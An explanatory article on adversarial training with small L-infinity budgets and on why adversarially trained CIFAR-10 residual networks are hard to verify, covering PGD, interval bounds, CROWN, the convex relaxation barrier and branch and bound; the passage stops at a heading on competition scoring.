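# Adversarial training with small L-infinity budgets as a route to verifiable robustness on CIFAR-10 residual networks

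## What are a perturbation budget, adversarial training and verification?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An attacker who knows the network can often make it return a wrong label by changing the picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

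Adversarial training is the usual defence. During training, an attack alters each picture within a set limit, called the perturbation budget, and the network learns to label the altered picture correctly. The trained network resists attacks much better than an ordinary one, but this has been shown only for attacks that people have tried. Neural network verification aims for a stronger guarantee, using a program called a verifier that tries to prove that no alteration up to a given size can change the label. The two can be combined by training a network to resist attacks and then trying to prove its resistance image by image. These proofs often fail, and they succeed most often when the alterations are very small. Much of the work on this combination uses small residual networks and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs.

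### CIFAR-10 and residual networks

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, giving 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 before feeding them to a network, so one brightness step becomes 1/255. This is why fractions with a denominator of 255 appear in this field.

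Each layer of the networks multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result. Every layer except the last then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces ten scores, one per class, and the highest score determines the label. Since a ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear. In any region of inputs where every ReLU's input stays on the same side of zero, the network is one linear function plus a constant.

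A residual network adds shortcuts to this scheme. In a residual block the output is the input plus a learned function of the input:

$$y = F(x) + x, \qquad F(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x),$$

with another ReLU after the addition. (If $F(x)$ and $x$ differ in size, the shortcut multiplies $x$ by a matrix to make them match.) He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the block to solve a puzzle about depth. On CIFAR-10, their plain network with 56 layers had a higher error than one with 20 layers, even on the training images, so overfitting could not be the reason. Yet a deeper network can always match a shallower one in principle: copy the shallow network and let the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. Ordinary training had trouble finding that solution. In a residual block it is easy to reach, because the block passes its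 input through once the weights of $F$ shrink to zero. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, going from 18 to 34 layers in 2015 raised the error of the plain network from 27.94% to 28.54% and lowered that of the residual network from 27.88% to 25.03%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models, and the most robust one at the standard CIFAR-10 budget is still a residual network, with widened layers. The shortcut does not in itself make a network harder to verify, because addition is linear and the ReLUs remain the only nonlinear operations.

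### The L-infinity ball

A proof that "no small change" alters the label needs an exact meaning of small. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference in any single colour value. The L-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon$ around an image $x$ is the set of all images within that distance:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i\}.$$

This "ball" is a box. An attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each within its own interval.

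At $\epsilon = 2/255$ each value may move by at most two brightness steps, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 118 to 122. At $\epsilon = 8/255$ the same value may range from 112 to 128. The two limits are about 0.8% and 3.1% of the full brightness range. With five possible levels for each of 3,072 values, the smaller box holds about $10^{2147}$ different whole-number images, far too many to check one at a time. The larger box is four times as wide in every direction and holds about $10^{3780}$.

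Tests of empirical robustness, meaning resistance to actual attacks, normally use the larger budget of 8/255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues chose it for the public CIFAR-10 leaderboard in *RobustBench*, following earlier work that used values small enough to leave an image's true label unchanged. Bunzel counts 98 models on that leaderboard, more than on any of the other three in the survey. Results at 1/255 or 2/255 therefore concern a much weaker attacker than the one assumed in most research on defences. Even a budget of 8/255 covers only a narrow range of changes to an image. A slight shift or rotation of a photograph, for instance, usually changes some pixel values by far more than that, and Croce and colleagues call robustness within the budget necessary but not sufficient.

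### Adversarial training and the PGD attack

Standard training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on unperturbed images small. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the true class $y$ of image $x$. Adversarial training replaces the loss at the image by the worst loss in the ball around it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

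$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The attacker looks for the image in the ball with the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses weights that keep that loss low on average (the outer minimum). The $\epsilon$ in this formula is the training budget.

No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training uses an attack to approximate it. The usual choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name is a little unfortunate, as the attack climbs the loss; it descends on the negative loss.) PGD starts at a random point in the ball and repeats one step several times. On the 0 to 255 scale, with step size $\alpha$, the step first computes

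$$\tilde{x}_i = x^t_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x^t_i}\right).$$

The gradient shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD keeps only the sign and moves every value by the same amount in the harmful direction. This makes sense in an L-infinity ball, where each value has its own allowance and gains nothing by leaving part of it unused, at least as long as the loss is roughly linear. The result may now lie outside the ball, or may not be a possible pixel value at all. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, gave a formula that repairs both faults at once:

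$$x^{t+1}_i = \min\{255,\; x_i+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; \tilde{x}_i\}\}.$$

Here $x_i$ without a superscript is the value in the original image. The terms with $\epsilon$ project the result back into the ball, and the terms 0 and 255 clip it to valid pixel values.

Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step size of 2 on CIFAR-10. With these settings, if a value was 120 in the original image, has reached 127 and has a positive gradient, the next step raises it to 129, and projection returns it to 128, the edge of the ball. If a second value was originally 252, is now 255 and also has a positive gradient, the step raises it to 257. The ball allows values up to 260 here, but pixel values cannot exceed 255, so clipping returns it to 255. If a third value was originally 60, is now 57 and has a negative gradient, the step lowers it to 55, which is within both limits and needs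 no correction.

Mądry and colleagues ran seven such steps for each training image, then updated the weights with the gradient of the loss at the final, perturbed image. They justified the update by Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of a smooth function at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply, because ReLU networks have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the training loss still fell steadily.

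Whether PGD comes close to the true maximum is a separate matter, and the whole difference between resisting attacks and being provably robust hangs on it. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that other attacks based on gradients will rarely do much better. It does not exclude an isolated point with a far higher loss, as they themselves acknowledged. An attack evaluates the loss at particular points, so its result can only be a lower bound on the worst case. (Certified training, a rival method, minimises a computed upper bound instead, or a mixture of the two.)

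### Verification, soundness and completeness

Verification asks about the entire ball. Write $f(x')_j$ for the score that the network gives to class $j$ on input $x'$. To prove the network robust on an image $x$ of class $y$, a verifier must show that

$$f(x')_y - f(x')_j > 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \in B_\epsilon(x) \text{ and every class } j \ne y.$$

For CIFAR-10 this means nine differences, each of which must stay positive throughout the ball. Here $\epsilon$ is the verification radius. A single image in the ball with a negative difference refutes the claim, but to prove it the verifier has to account for every image in the ball.

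The direct way would be to compute the minimum of each score difference over the ball. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that this problem is NP-complete, and that the running time of known algorithms grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. Verifiers therefore begin by computing a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum, which takes less computation. Suppose that the score for "cat" exceeds the score for "dog" by at least 0.4 everywhere in the ball. A lower bound of 0.1 is enough to prove that "cat" scores higher throughout the ball, while a lower bound of −0.3 is also correct but too loose to prove it. Linear relaxation, which replaces ReLUs with straight lines, gives such bounds quickly. When they are too loose, a search called branch and bound can tighten them by splitting the problem into cases.

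*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) defines a verification method as sound if everything it proves is true, and as complete if it can prove everything that is true. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "robust" is complete. A method that computes one lower bound and stops is sound but incomplete, as the −0.3 example shows. Branch and bound on a ReLU network can be both sound and complete, given unlimited time.

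Verification experiments are divided into instances. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property to check and a timeout. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) used limits of 60 or 300 seconds per query and noted that such limits make a verifier that is complete in principle incomplete in practice, because some instances end without an answer.

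Soundness proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds them. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The result shows that a proof about the idealised network may not hold for the deployed one. It does not show that proofs about ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are wrong, because the networks in the study were built to deceive verifiers.

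The annual competition has a milder form of the same problem, because rounding can make a counterexample near the boundary valid on one machine and invalid on another. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a lack of robustness must produce a counterexample. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated limits and fixed one software setup for recomputing the output. If that output satisfies the conditions only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool that produced the counterexample keeps its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

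### Four accuracies in a fixed order

Attacks and proofs approach the same unknown quantity from opposite sides. The true robust accuracy of a network is the share of test images that it classifies correctly throughout the ball. PGD accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which PGD finds no misclassified perturbation. Verified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that none exists. Together with clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed images classified correctly, they obey

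$$\text{verified} \;\le\; \text{true robust} \;\le\; \text{PGD} \;\le\; \text{clean}.$$

The first inequality holds because verification is sound, meaning that any image with a valid proof is robust. The second holds because PGD cannot find a misclassified perturbation where none exists, though it may miss one that does. The third holds because PGD accuracy counts only images that the network classified correctly before any perturbation.

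Ten images make this concrete:

| Images | Unperturbed image | PGD attack | Verifier | Truly robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | correct | fails | proof | yes |
| 7 | correct | fails | no answer | unknown |
| 8 and 9 | correct | succeeds | no proof possible | no |
| 10 | wrong | not needed | not needed | no |

Clean accuracy is 90%, PGD accuracy is 70% and verified accuracy is 60%. The true robust accuracy is either 60% or 70%, depending on whether the network is robust on image 7. It may be robust there, with the verifier failing to prove it because its bounds were too loose or it ran out of time. Or the ball may contain a misclassified image that PGD missed. A stronger attack or a stronger verifier might settle the question.

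In real experiments, the undecided group can be most of the test set. De Palma adversarially trained a seven-layer convolutional network (without residual blocks) at 2/255. Its accuracy is 88.23% on clean images and 73.26% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that, like PGD, gives an upper limit on robust accuracy. With up to 600 seconds per image, the verified accuracy on the first 500 test images is 1.2%, or six images. From these numbers alone, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between about 1% and 73%.

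A stronger attack gives a tighter upper limit on robust accuracy. In 2017 the wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at 8/255, had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. The same network kept 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty. By 2021 Croce and colleagues were using AutoAttack to test every model on their leaderboard, and for almost all of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publication had reported. AutoAttack left one model with 18.50%, but repeating one of its four attacks from more random starting points cut that to 7.40%. Networks have improved a great deal since. The best in Bunzel's 2026 survey has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, though the second figure is still an upper limit rather than a proven accuracy.

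The ordering is also guaranteed only when all four figures refer to the same images and the same ball. One of De Palma's networks for TinyImageNet, another image collection, has 32.30% under attack and 32.6% verified, because the first figure covers the whole test set and the second only its first 500 images.

### Training budget and verification radius

The training budget limits how far the attacker can perturb an input during training, and the verification radius sets the size of the ball that a proof must cover afterwards. The two can differ. Ferrari and colleagues trained two residual networks of identical architecture, one with a budget of 4/255 and eight attack steps and the other with a budget of 8/255 and twenty steps, then verified both at a radius of 1/255.

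Changing the radius changes the claim about a network but not the network itself. The ball of radius 1/255 lies inside the ball of radius 2/255, so a proof for the larger ball also covers the smaller one, and a given network's true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as the radius grows. Changing the training budget produces a different network, with different weights and usually a different clean accuracy, and no such rule connects it to the old one. Only experiments can show whether a larger budget makes proofs at a fixed radius easier. Most papers write $\epsilon$ for both quantities, so "robust at $\epsilon = 2/255$" may refer to the budget used in training, the radius of an attack, or the radius of a proof.

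## Why is a network that resists attacks still hard to prove robust?

Part of the difference between PGD accuracy and verified accuracy arises because attacks miss some adversarial examples. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal et al., 2018) gives an example from MNIST. PGD, run for 200 steps with ten random restarts, failed to make a small network misclassify a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search of the same L-infinity ball found a perturbed version of the image that the network classified as a two.

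However, most of the difference seems to come from the verifiers' loose bounds rather than from adversarial examples that attacks miss. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran a complete solver on four adversarially trained MNIST classifiers, with a time limit of one hour. The solver found counterexamples that raised the known error rate above PGD's by between 0.01 and 2.9 percentage points. Fast verifiers failed on far more images than that, including more than half of the test set for two of the four classifiers.

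### Interval bounds

The cheapest way to bound a network's scores is to push the whole ball through it as a box, one layer at a time. Each unit gets an interval that contains its value for every image in the ball. Gowal and colleagues describe the box by the centres $\mu$ and half-widths $r$ of these intervals. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns them into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

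where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is even simpler: apply it to both ends of the interval. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

The result is sound, but it can be very loose, because the rule for $r'$ assumes that all inputs of a unit can take their worst values at once. A toy network from Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, makes the problem visible. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −2 and 2, and computes

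$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2), \qquad y = -a-b.$$

The task is to prove that $y > -5$. Both ReLU inputs lie in $[-4, 4]$, so $a$ and $b$ both lie in $[0, 4]$, and interval arithmetic gives $y \ge -8$, which is too weak to prove the claim. The true minimum is $-4$, because $a$ and $b$ are never both positive (whenever $x_1+x_2$ is positive, $b$ is zero). Interval arithmetic loses this connection because it bounds $a$ and $b$ separately.

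The intervals widen with depth because half-widths add up without cancelling. Suppose the absolute weights in each row of $W$ sum to 3 and every ReLU stays positive. After ten layers, a half-width of 1/255 has grown by a factor of $3^{10}$, to about 232, which is far too wide to tell one class from another.

### CROWN and backward substitution

Linear bounds avoid much of this loss by expressing each unit as a function of the layer before it, so that common inputs can cancel. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced the method called CROWN. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Let $z$ be the input of the ReLU, with known bounds $l \le z \le u$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU returns $z$ itself, and if $u \le 0$, it returns zero. In both cases the ReLU is stable, and a single line describes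 it exactly. If $l < 0 < u$, the ReLU is unstable, and CROWN uses

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph on $[l, u]$. Any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid for the lower line. CROWN uses $\alpha = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

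To get a lower bound on a score difference such as "cat" minus "dog", CROWN then works backwards from the output:

1. Write the difference as a linear function of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output by one of its two lines. An output with a positive coefficient gets its lower line and one with a negative coefficient gets its upper line, so the result can only be too low.
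3. Each ReLU input is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute that function and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the colour values of the image remain.

What is left is a linear function $A\cdot x + d$ that lies below the score difference everywhere in the ball. Its minimum needs no search. The worst image moves every colour value by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its coefficient, which gives

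$$A\cdot x_0 - \epsilon\,\|A\|_1 + d,$$

where $x_0$ is the original image and $\|A\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. If this number is positive, the proof for that pair of classes is complete. The scheme has lasted: *Certified but Private* (2026) still describes CROWN as the same alternation of relaxing the ReLUs and substituting the linear maps.

In the toy network both ReLU inputs range over $[-4, 4]$, so the upper lines are $a \le \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+2$ and $b \le \tfrac12(-x_1-x_2)+2$. Both outputs enter $y$ with a negative coefficient, so CROWN uses these upper lines:

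$$y \;\ge\; -\tfrac12(x_1+x_2) - 2 + \tfrac12(x_1+x_2) - 2 \;=\; -4.$$

The inputs cancel, and the bound equals the true minimum. This proves $y > -5$, where intervals got no further than −8.

Drawing the lines requires $l$ and $u$ for every ReLU in the network. CROWN finds them by running the same backward substitution for every unit, layer by layer from the first. For $m$ layers of $n$ units, the computation grows in proportion to $m^2n^3$. This is much more than two passes through the network, but it is polynomial, not exponential. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 units. By 2021 Müller, Serre and colleagues, in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, could handle residual networks with almost a million units on a graphics processor. Their program is based on DeepPoly, which is as precise as CROWN.

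Müller and colleagues also tested how much the extra computation helps by trying to prove robustness at a radius of 1/500, about half a brightness step, on two residual networks trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. A faster variant of CROWN, which uses intervals for the hidden layers, verified no images on either network. Full backward substitution verified 651 of the 768 correctly classified images on the smaller network and 648 of 823 on the larger. So in 2021 linear bounds could already verify most images at a very small radius. De Palma's 2026 result of 1.2% verified accuracy, on a different adversarially trained network, is for a radius about four times as large. Much of the radius's strong effect comes from how a single ReLU behaves.

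### The gap at a single ReLU

Consider a ReLU in the first hidden layer, with weights $w$. On the unperturbed image its input has the value $c$. An attacker can move each colour value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the input, or in whichever direction lowers it, so over the ball the input ranges from $c-r$ to $c+r$ with

$$r = \epsilon\,\|w\|_1.$$

The ReLU is unstable exactly when this interval contains zero in its interior, that is, when $|c| < r$.

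How far above the ReLU can the upper line be? To the left of zero the ReLU is flat while the line rises, so the gap grows. To the right the ReLU rises with slope 1 and the line with a smaller slope, so the gap shrinks. The largest gap is therefore at $z = 0$, where the ReLU is zero and the height of the line is

$$\frac{-ul}{u-l} \;=\; \frac{(r+c)(r-c)}{2r} \;=\; \frac{r^2-c^2}{2r}.$$

The lower line also has a gap. With CROWN's choice of slope, the gap is largest at the end of the interval nearer to zero, where it equals $r - |c|$.

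Take $c = 0.3$ and $\|w\|_1 = 100$:

| Verification radius | Half-width $r$ | Range of the input | Largest gap, upper line | Largest gap, lower line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 0.196 | 0.104 to 0.496 | 0 (stable) | 0 (stable) |
| 1/255 | 0.392 | −0.092 to 0.692 | 0.081 | 0.092 |
| 2/255 | 0.784 | −0.484 to 1.084 | 0.335 | 0.484 |
| 4/255 | 1.569 | −1.269 to 1.869 | 0.756 | 1.269 |
| 8/255 | 3.137 | −2.837 to 3.437 | 1.554 | 2.837 |

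Doubling the radius from 1/255 to 2/255 roughly quadruples the gap of the upper line, but the growth rate depends on how large $r$ is relative to $|c|$. When $r$ is much larger than $|c|$, the gap approaches $r/2$, so doubling the radius only doubles the gap, as nearly happens between 4/255 and 8/255. The gap is zero until the ReLU becomes unstable, and just past that point doubling the radius increases it much more than fourfold. Very small radii therefore help in two ways. Many ReLUs are still stable and add no gap, and the unstable ones have often only just become unstable, so their gaps are small.

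The formula also implies that a network could be easier to verify at a fixed radius if smaller weights reduce $r$ or inputs farther from zero increase $|c|$.

### How the gaps build up with depth

One gap of 0.081 would rarely prevent a proof, but a CIFAR-10 network may have thousands of unstable ReLUs. Each time backward substitution replaces a ReLU by a line, the bound loses the distance between the two, multiplied by the size of the coefficient with which that ReLU enters. If $A_i$ is the coefficient of unstable ReLU $i$ and $g_i$ is the largest gap of the line used for it, then

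$$\text{true minimum} - \text{computed bound} \;\le\; \sum_i |A_i|\,g_i.$$

A proof is certain to succeed if this sum is smaller than the true minimum of the score difference. It may succeed even if the sum is larger, because the gaps do not all reach their maximum on the same image.

The sum understates the effect of depth, because the gaps in later layers depend on those in earlier ones. Suppose that a unit in the second layer takes in 50 ReLUs like the one in the table, each with weight 0.1. At a radius of 1/255, its computed upper bound can exceed its true maximum by up to $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.081$, or about 0.41. If the unit's true maximum is −0.3, its ReLU always returns zero. But the computed bound may be as high as 0.11, in which case the verifier has to treat the ReLU as unstable and accept a gap that exact bounds would avoid. At 2/255, the excess can reach 1.67. The verifier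 then uses the inflated bounds to draw the second layer's lines, which loosens the third layer's bounds, and so on. Salman and colleagues list this accumulation among the main sources of looseness and warn that it can be a problem for very deep networks.

A network can resist every attack and still fail verification because the verifier's lower bound may come from a combination of unit values that no image in the ball can produce. An attack evaluates the network on actual images, so such combinations never arise.

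### What a skip connection does

In residual networks, bounds can also lose information at the addition $F(x)+x$ that ends each block, because interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately even though both depend on $x$. For example, if a block has a single input $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ and $F(x) = -x/2$, its true output is $x/2$, which lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Interval arithmetic bounds $x$ by $[-1, 1]$ and $F(x)$ by $[-0.5, 0.5]$, then adds the endpoints to get $[-1.5, 1.5]$, which is three times too wide. After four such blocks in a row, with no ReLUs in between, the bounds are $3^4 = 81$ times too wide.

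Linear bounds keep track of how the shortcut and $F$ both depend on $x$. Backward substitution finds a coefficient of 1 along the shortcut and −1/2 through $F$, adds them to get $x/2$, and returns the exact range. Linear bounds can also capture the cancellation when the block contains a ReLU. For $F(x) = -\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x \in [-1, 1]$, the true output range is $[-1, 0.5]$. Interval bounds give $[-1.5, 1]$, while CROWN's lower line $\tfrac34x - \tfrac14$ and upper line $\tfrac12x$ give the exact range. With many unstable ReLUs in the branch, the result will normally not be exact, but the looseness then comes from the ReLUs and not from the addition.

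Software that does this has to take the steps in the right order. For early programs, people had to derive the bounds by hand for each type of network. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extended CROWN to any network that can be drawn as a graph without loops. Its algorithm processes a node only after adding up the coefficients from all the later nodes that use it. In a residual block, the algorithm therefore adds the coefficients from the two branches at the block's input before substituting further back. Müller and colleagues do the same on graphics processors by substituting through each branch separately and adding the two sets of coefficients where the branches begin.

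### The limit of treating each ReLU alone

CROWN uses only one lower line for each unstable ReLU, although both $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge z$ are true. Keeping both, along with the upper line, confines the ReLU to a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains its whole graph between $l$ and $u$. A verifier that uses the full triangle for every ReLU may still fail to prove many true robustness claims.

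Salman and colleagues tested this hope in 2019. With the triangles in place, bounding a score difference becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly. They solved such programs for the lower and upper limits of the hidden units too, so that every triangle was as small as this approach allows. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines. Among the networks were three MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units, each adversarially trained with PGD and then tested at a radius equal to its training budget. Converted from error rates to accuracies, the results were:

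| Budget and radius (brightness from 0 to 1) | Clean | PGD | Verified, complete solver | Verified, full triangles | Verified, fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 94.2% | 90.0% | 86.6% |
| 0.05 | 98.4% | 93.9% | 88.6% | 76.7% | 66.9% |
| 0.10 | 96.7% | 84.1% | 65.6% | 38.4% | 28.7% |

The full triangles improve on the fast bounds in every row, but most of the gap to PGD accuracy remains at the larger radii. The gap is much smaller at 0.03, though budget and radius rise together in this table, so their effects can't be separated. At 0.10, the complete solver proved robustness for 27 percentage points of images that the triangles left unproved, so those failures are due to the relaxation, not the network. On ten sample CIFAR-10 images, the largest radius that the relaxations could certify was 1.5 to 2 times smaller than the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded.

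Salman and colleagues call this limit a convex relaxation barrier. They proved that it applies both to verifiers that relax the ReLUs directly and to those that solve a dual problem, in which every valid choice of multipliers gives a lower bound. The best bound is the same for both, as long as the method relaxes each ReLU separately.

The reason is that several ReLUs share the same inputs. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in $[-1, 1]$ and consider

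$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

The true maximum is 2. Each ReLU input ranges over $[-2, 2]$, so at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5, and the relaxed maximum is 3. Neither triangle can be any smaller. The error arises because the relaxation allows both outputs to be 1.5 at once, when both are actually 1 at that point. To exclude this, a verifier needs a joint constraint on the two ReLUs, such as "the sum is at most 2".

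Joint constraints of this kind are one way past the barrier, and Ferrari and colleagues built them into a complete verifier in 2022. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) presents another, which still handles one unit at a time. It relaxes the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, so the constraint applies to the unit's individual inputs and not just their total. The improvement over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. An exact description may need exponentially many inequalities, but an algorithm can find the most useful one in linear time. A fast version of the method proved robustness in more cases than the best possible triangle relaxation. The barrier therefore limits only a class of verification methods.

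How much the barrier matters also depends on how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues trained the same two-layer architecture with certified training at a budget of 0.10. The resulting network had a PGD accuracy of 86.6%, close to the adversarially trained network's 84.1%, but full triangles verified 82.8% of the images for it and 38.4% for the adversarially trained network. Certified training directly penalises loose bounds because its loss is computed from them. The adversarial training loss depends only on the scores of the images that PGD finds, so it does not directly penalise unstable ReLUs.

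Verification time also depends on how the network was trained. Müller and colleagues' program first computes interval bounds, then skips backward substitution for any ReLU that is stable within those bounds. In 2021, its median time per image on an 18-layer residual network with certified training was 17 milliseconds at a radius of 8/255. On a PGD-trained network of the same depth and size, the median was 397 seconds, even though the radius was only 1/500. The network with certified training classified 372 of 1,000 images correctly, compared with 823 for the PGD-trained network.

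### Branch and bound

A verifier can remove the gap at an unstable ReLU by treating the cases $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 0$ separately, because the ReLU is linear in each. It must then solve two problems instead of one.

Bunel and colleagues describe this search in general form. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original task. It takes one from the list, chooses an unstable ReLU, splits the subproblem into the two cases and computes a lower bound for each. A case with a positive lower bound cannot contain a counterexample, so the verifier drops it. Any other case goes on the list. During the search, the verifier also evaluates the network on actual images. An image with a negative score difference is a counterexample and ends the search. If the list becomes empty, the property is proved.

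A small example shows the effect of a split. Let the score difference be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac12x + 0.2$ for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. Its true minimum is 0.2, at $x = 0$. CROWN replaces the ReLU by the lower line $x$, which leaves $\tfrac12x + 0.2$, with a minimum of −0.3. The proof fails. After a split, the difference is $\tfrac12x + 0.2$ for $x \ge 0$ and $-\tfrac12x + 0.2$ for $x \le 0$. The minimum is 0.2 in both cases, and the proof is complete. (A lower line with slope 1/2 would have worked without any split, and later verifiers search for such slopes.)

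The verifier sometimes has to split more than one ReLU. In the earlier example with $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, restricting the first ReLU's input to positive values leaves the relaxed maximum at 3, and the verifier must split both ReLUs to bring it down to 2. In the worst case it must split every unstable ReLU. A network with $N$ ReLUs has up to $2^N$ patterns of positive and negative inputs (*Learning to Split*, 2025). The network is linear and easy to check within each pattern, but 100 unstable ReLUs allow about $10^{30}$ patterns.

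Splitting the input ranges instead does not help with images. Bunel and colleagues found that halving the ranges worked well on networks with only a few inputs, such as an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, halving each range once would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes.

In practice the search can end long before the worst case, because once a case has a positive lower bound, the verifier doesn't need to split it further. How soon the search ends depends on the number of unstable ReLUs and on the margin, which is the true minimum of the score difference over the ball. As a simplified example, suppose that there are 30 unstable ReLUs, that each lowers the bound by 0.1, and that splitting a ReLU removes exactly the loss it causes. If the margin is just over 1, the verifier can leave 10 ReLUs unsplit but has to split the other 20 along every path, which gives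 $2^{20}$ cases, about a million. If the margin is just over 2, it needs to split only 10, which gives 1,024 cases. If the margin is just over 1 but there are only 20 unstable ReLUs, it also needs to split 10, which again gives 1,024 cases. With the same margin and 10 unstable ReLUs, it needs no splits.

Real searches are less regular because a split also tightens the bounds of other ReLUs, sometimes enough to make them stable, and some splits achieve far more than others. *Learning to Split* gives a toy network in which splitting one ReLU lets the verifier discard a whole case immediately, while splitting a different one first leaves both cases open. Verifiers therefore rank the candidate splits. The rule of Bunel and colleagues estimates in a single backward pass how much each split would raise the lower bound. A later rule, described in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*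 (2026), uses those estimates to shortlist splits, then tries each one before choosing. Good choices make the tree smaller, but the worst case remains exponential. Ferrari and colleagues observed that branch and bound works well on networks with relatively few unstable ReLUs and becomes less effective as their number grows, since each split then removes only a small part of the total looseness.

Verification is hardest when the minimum margin is small and positive. If it is clearly negative, an attack will usually find a counterexample quickly, and if it is large and positive, the verifier can close cases early. Just above zero, no counterexample exists, and almost any looseness left in the bounds keeps a case open. Enlarging the verification radius can reduce the margin but never increases it. It also makes more ReLUs unstable and widens the gap at each of them. Bunel and colleagues observed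 that a task's difficulty depends on the radius as well as the size of the network, so they built test sets that check the same property of one network at several radii.

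## Why do verification competitions use networks trained on small budgets?

A verification competition needs tasks that some tools can solve and others cannot. If the verification radius is large, attacks refute most instances or the bounds become too loose for any tool to prove anything, while if the network is easy to bound, every tool proves everything. In 2021, the field's annual competition used two residual networks adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255, which provided tasks between these extremes.

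### How the competition scores verifiers

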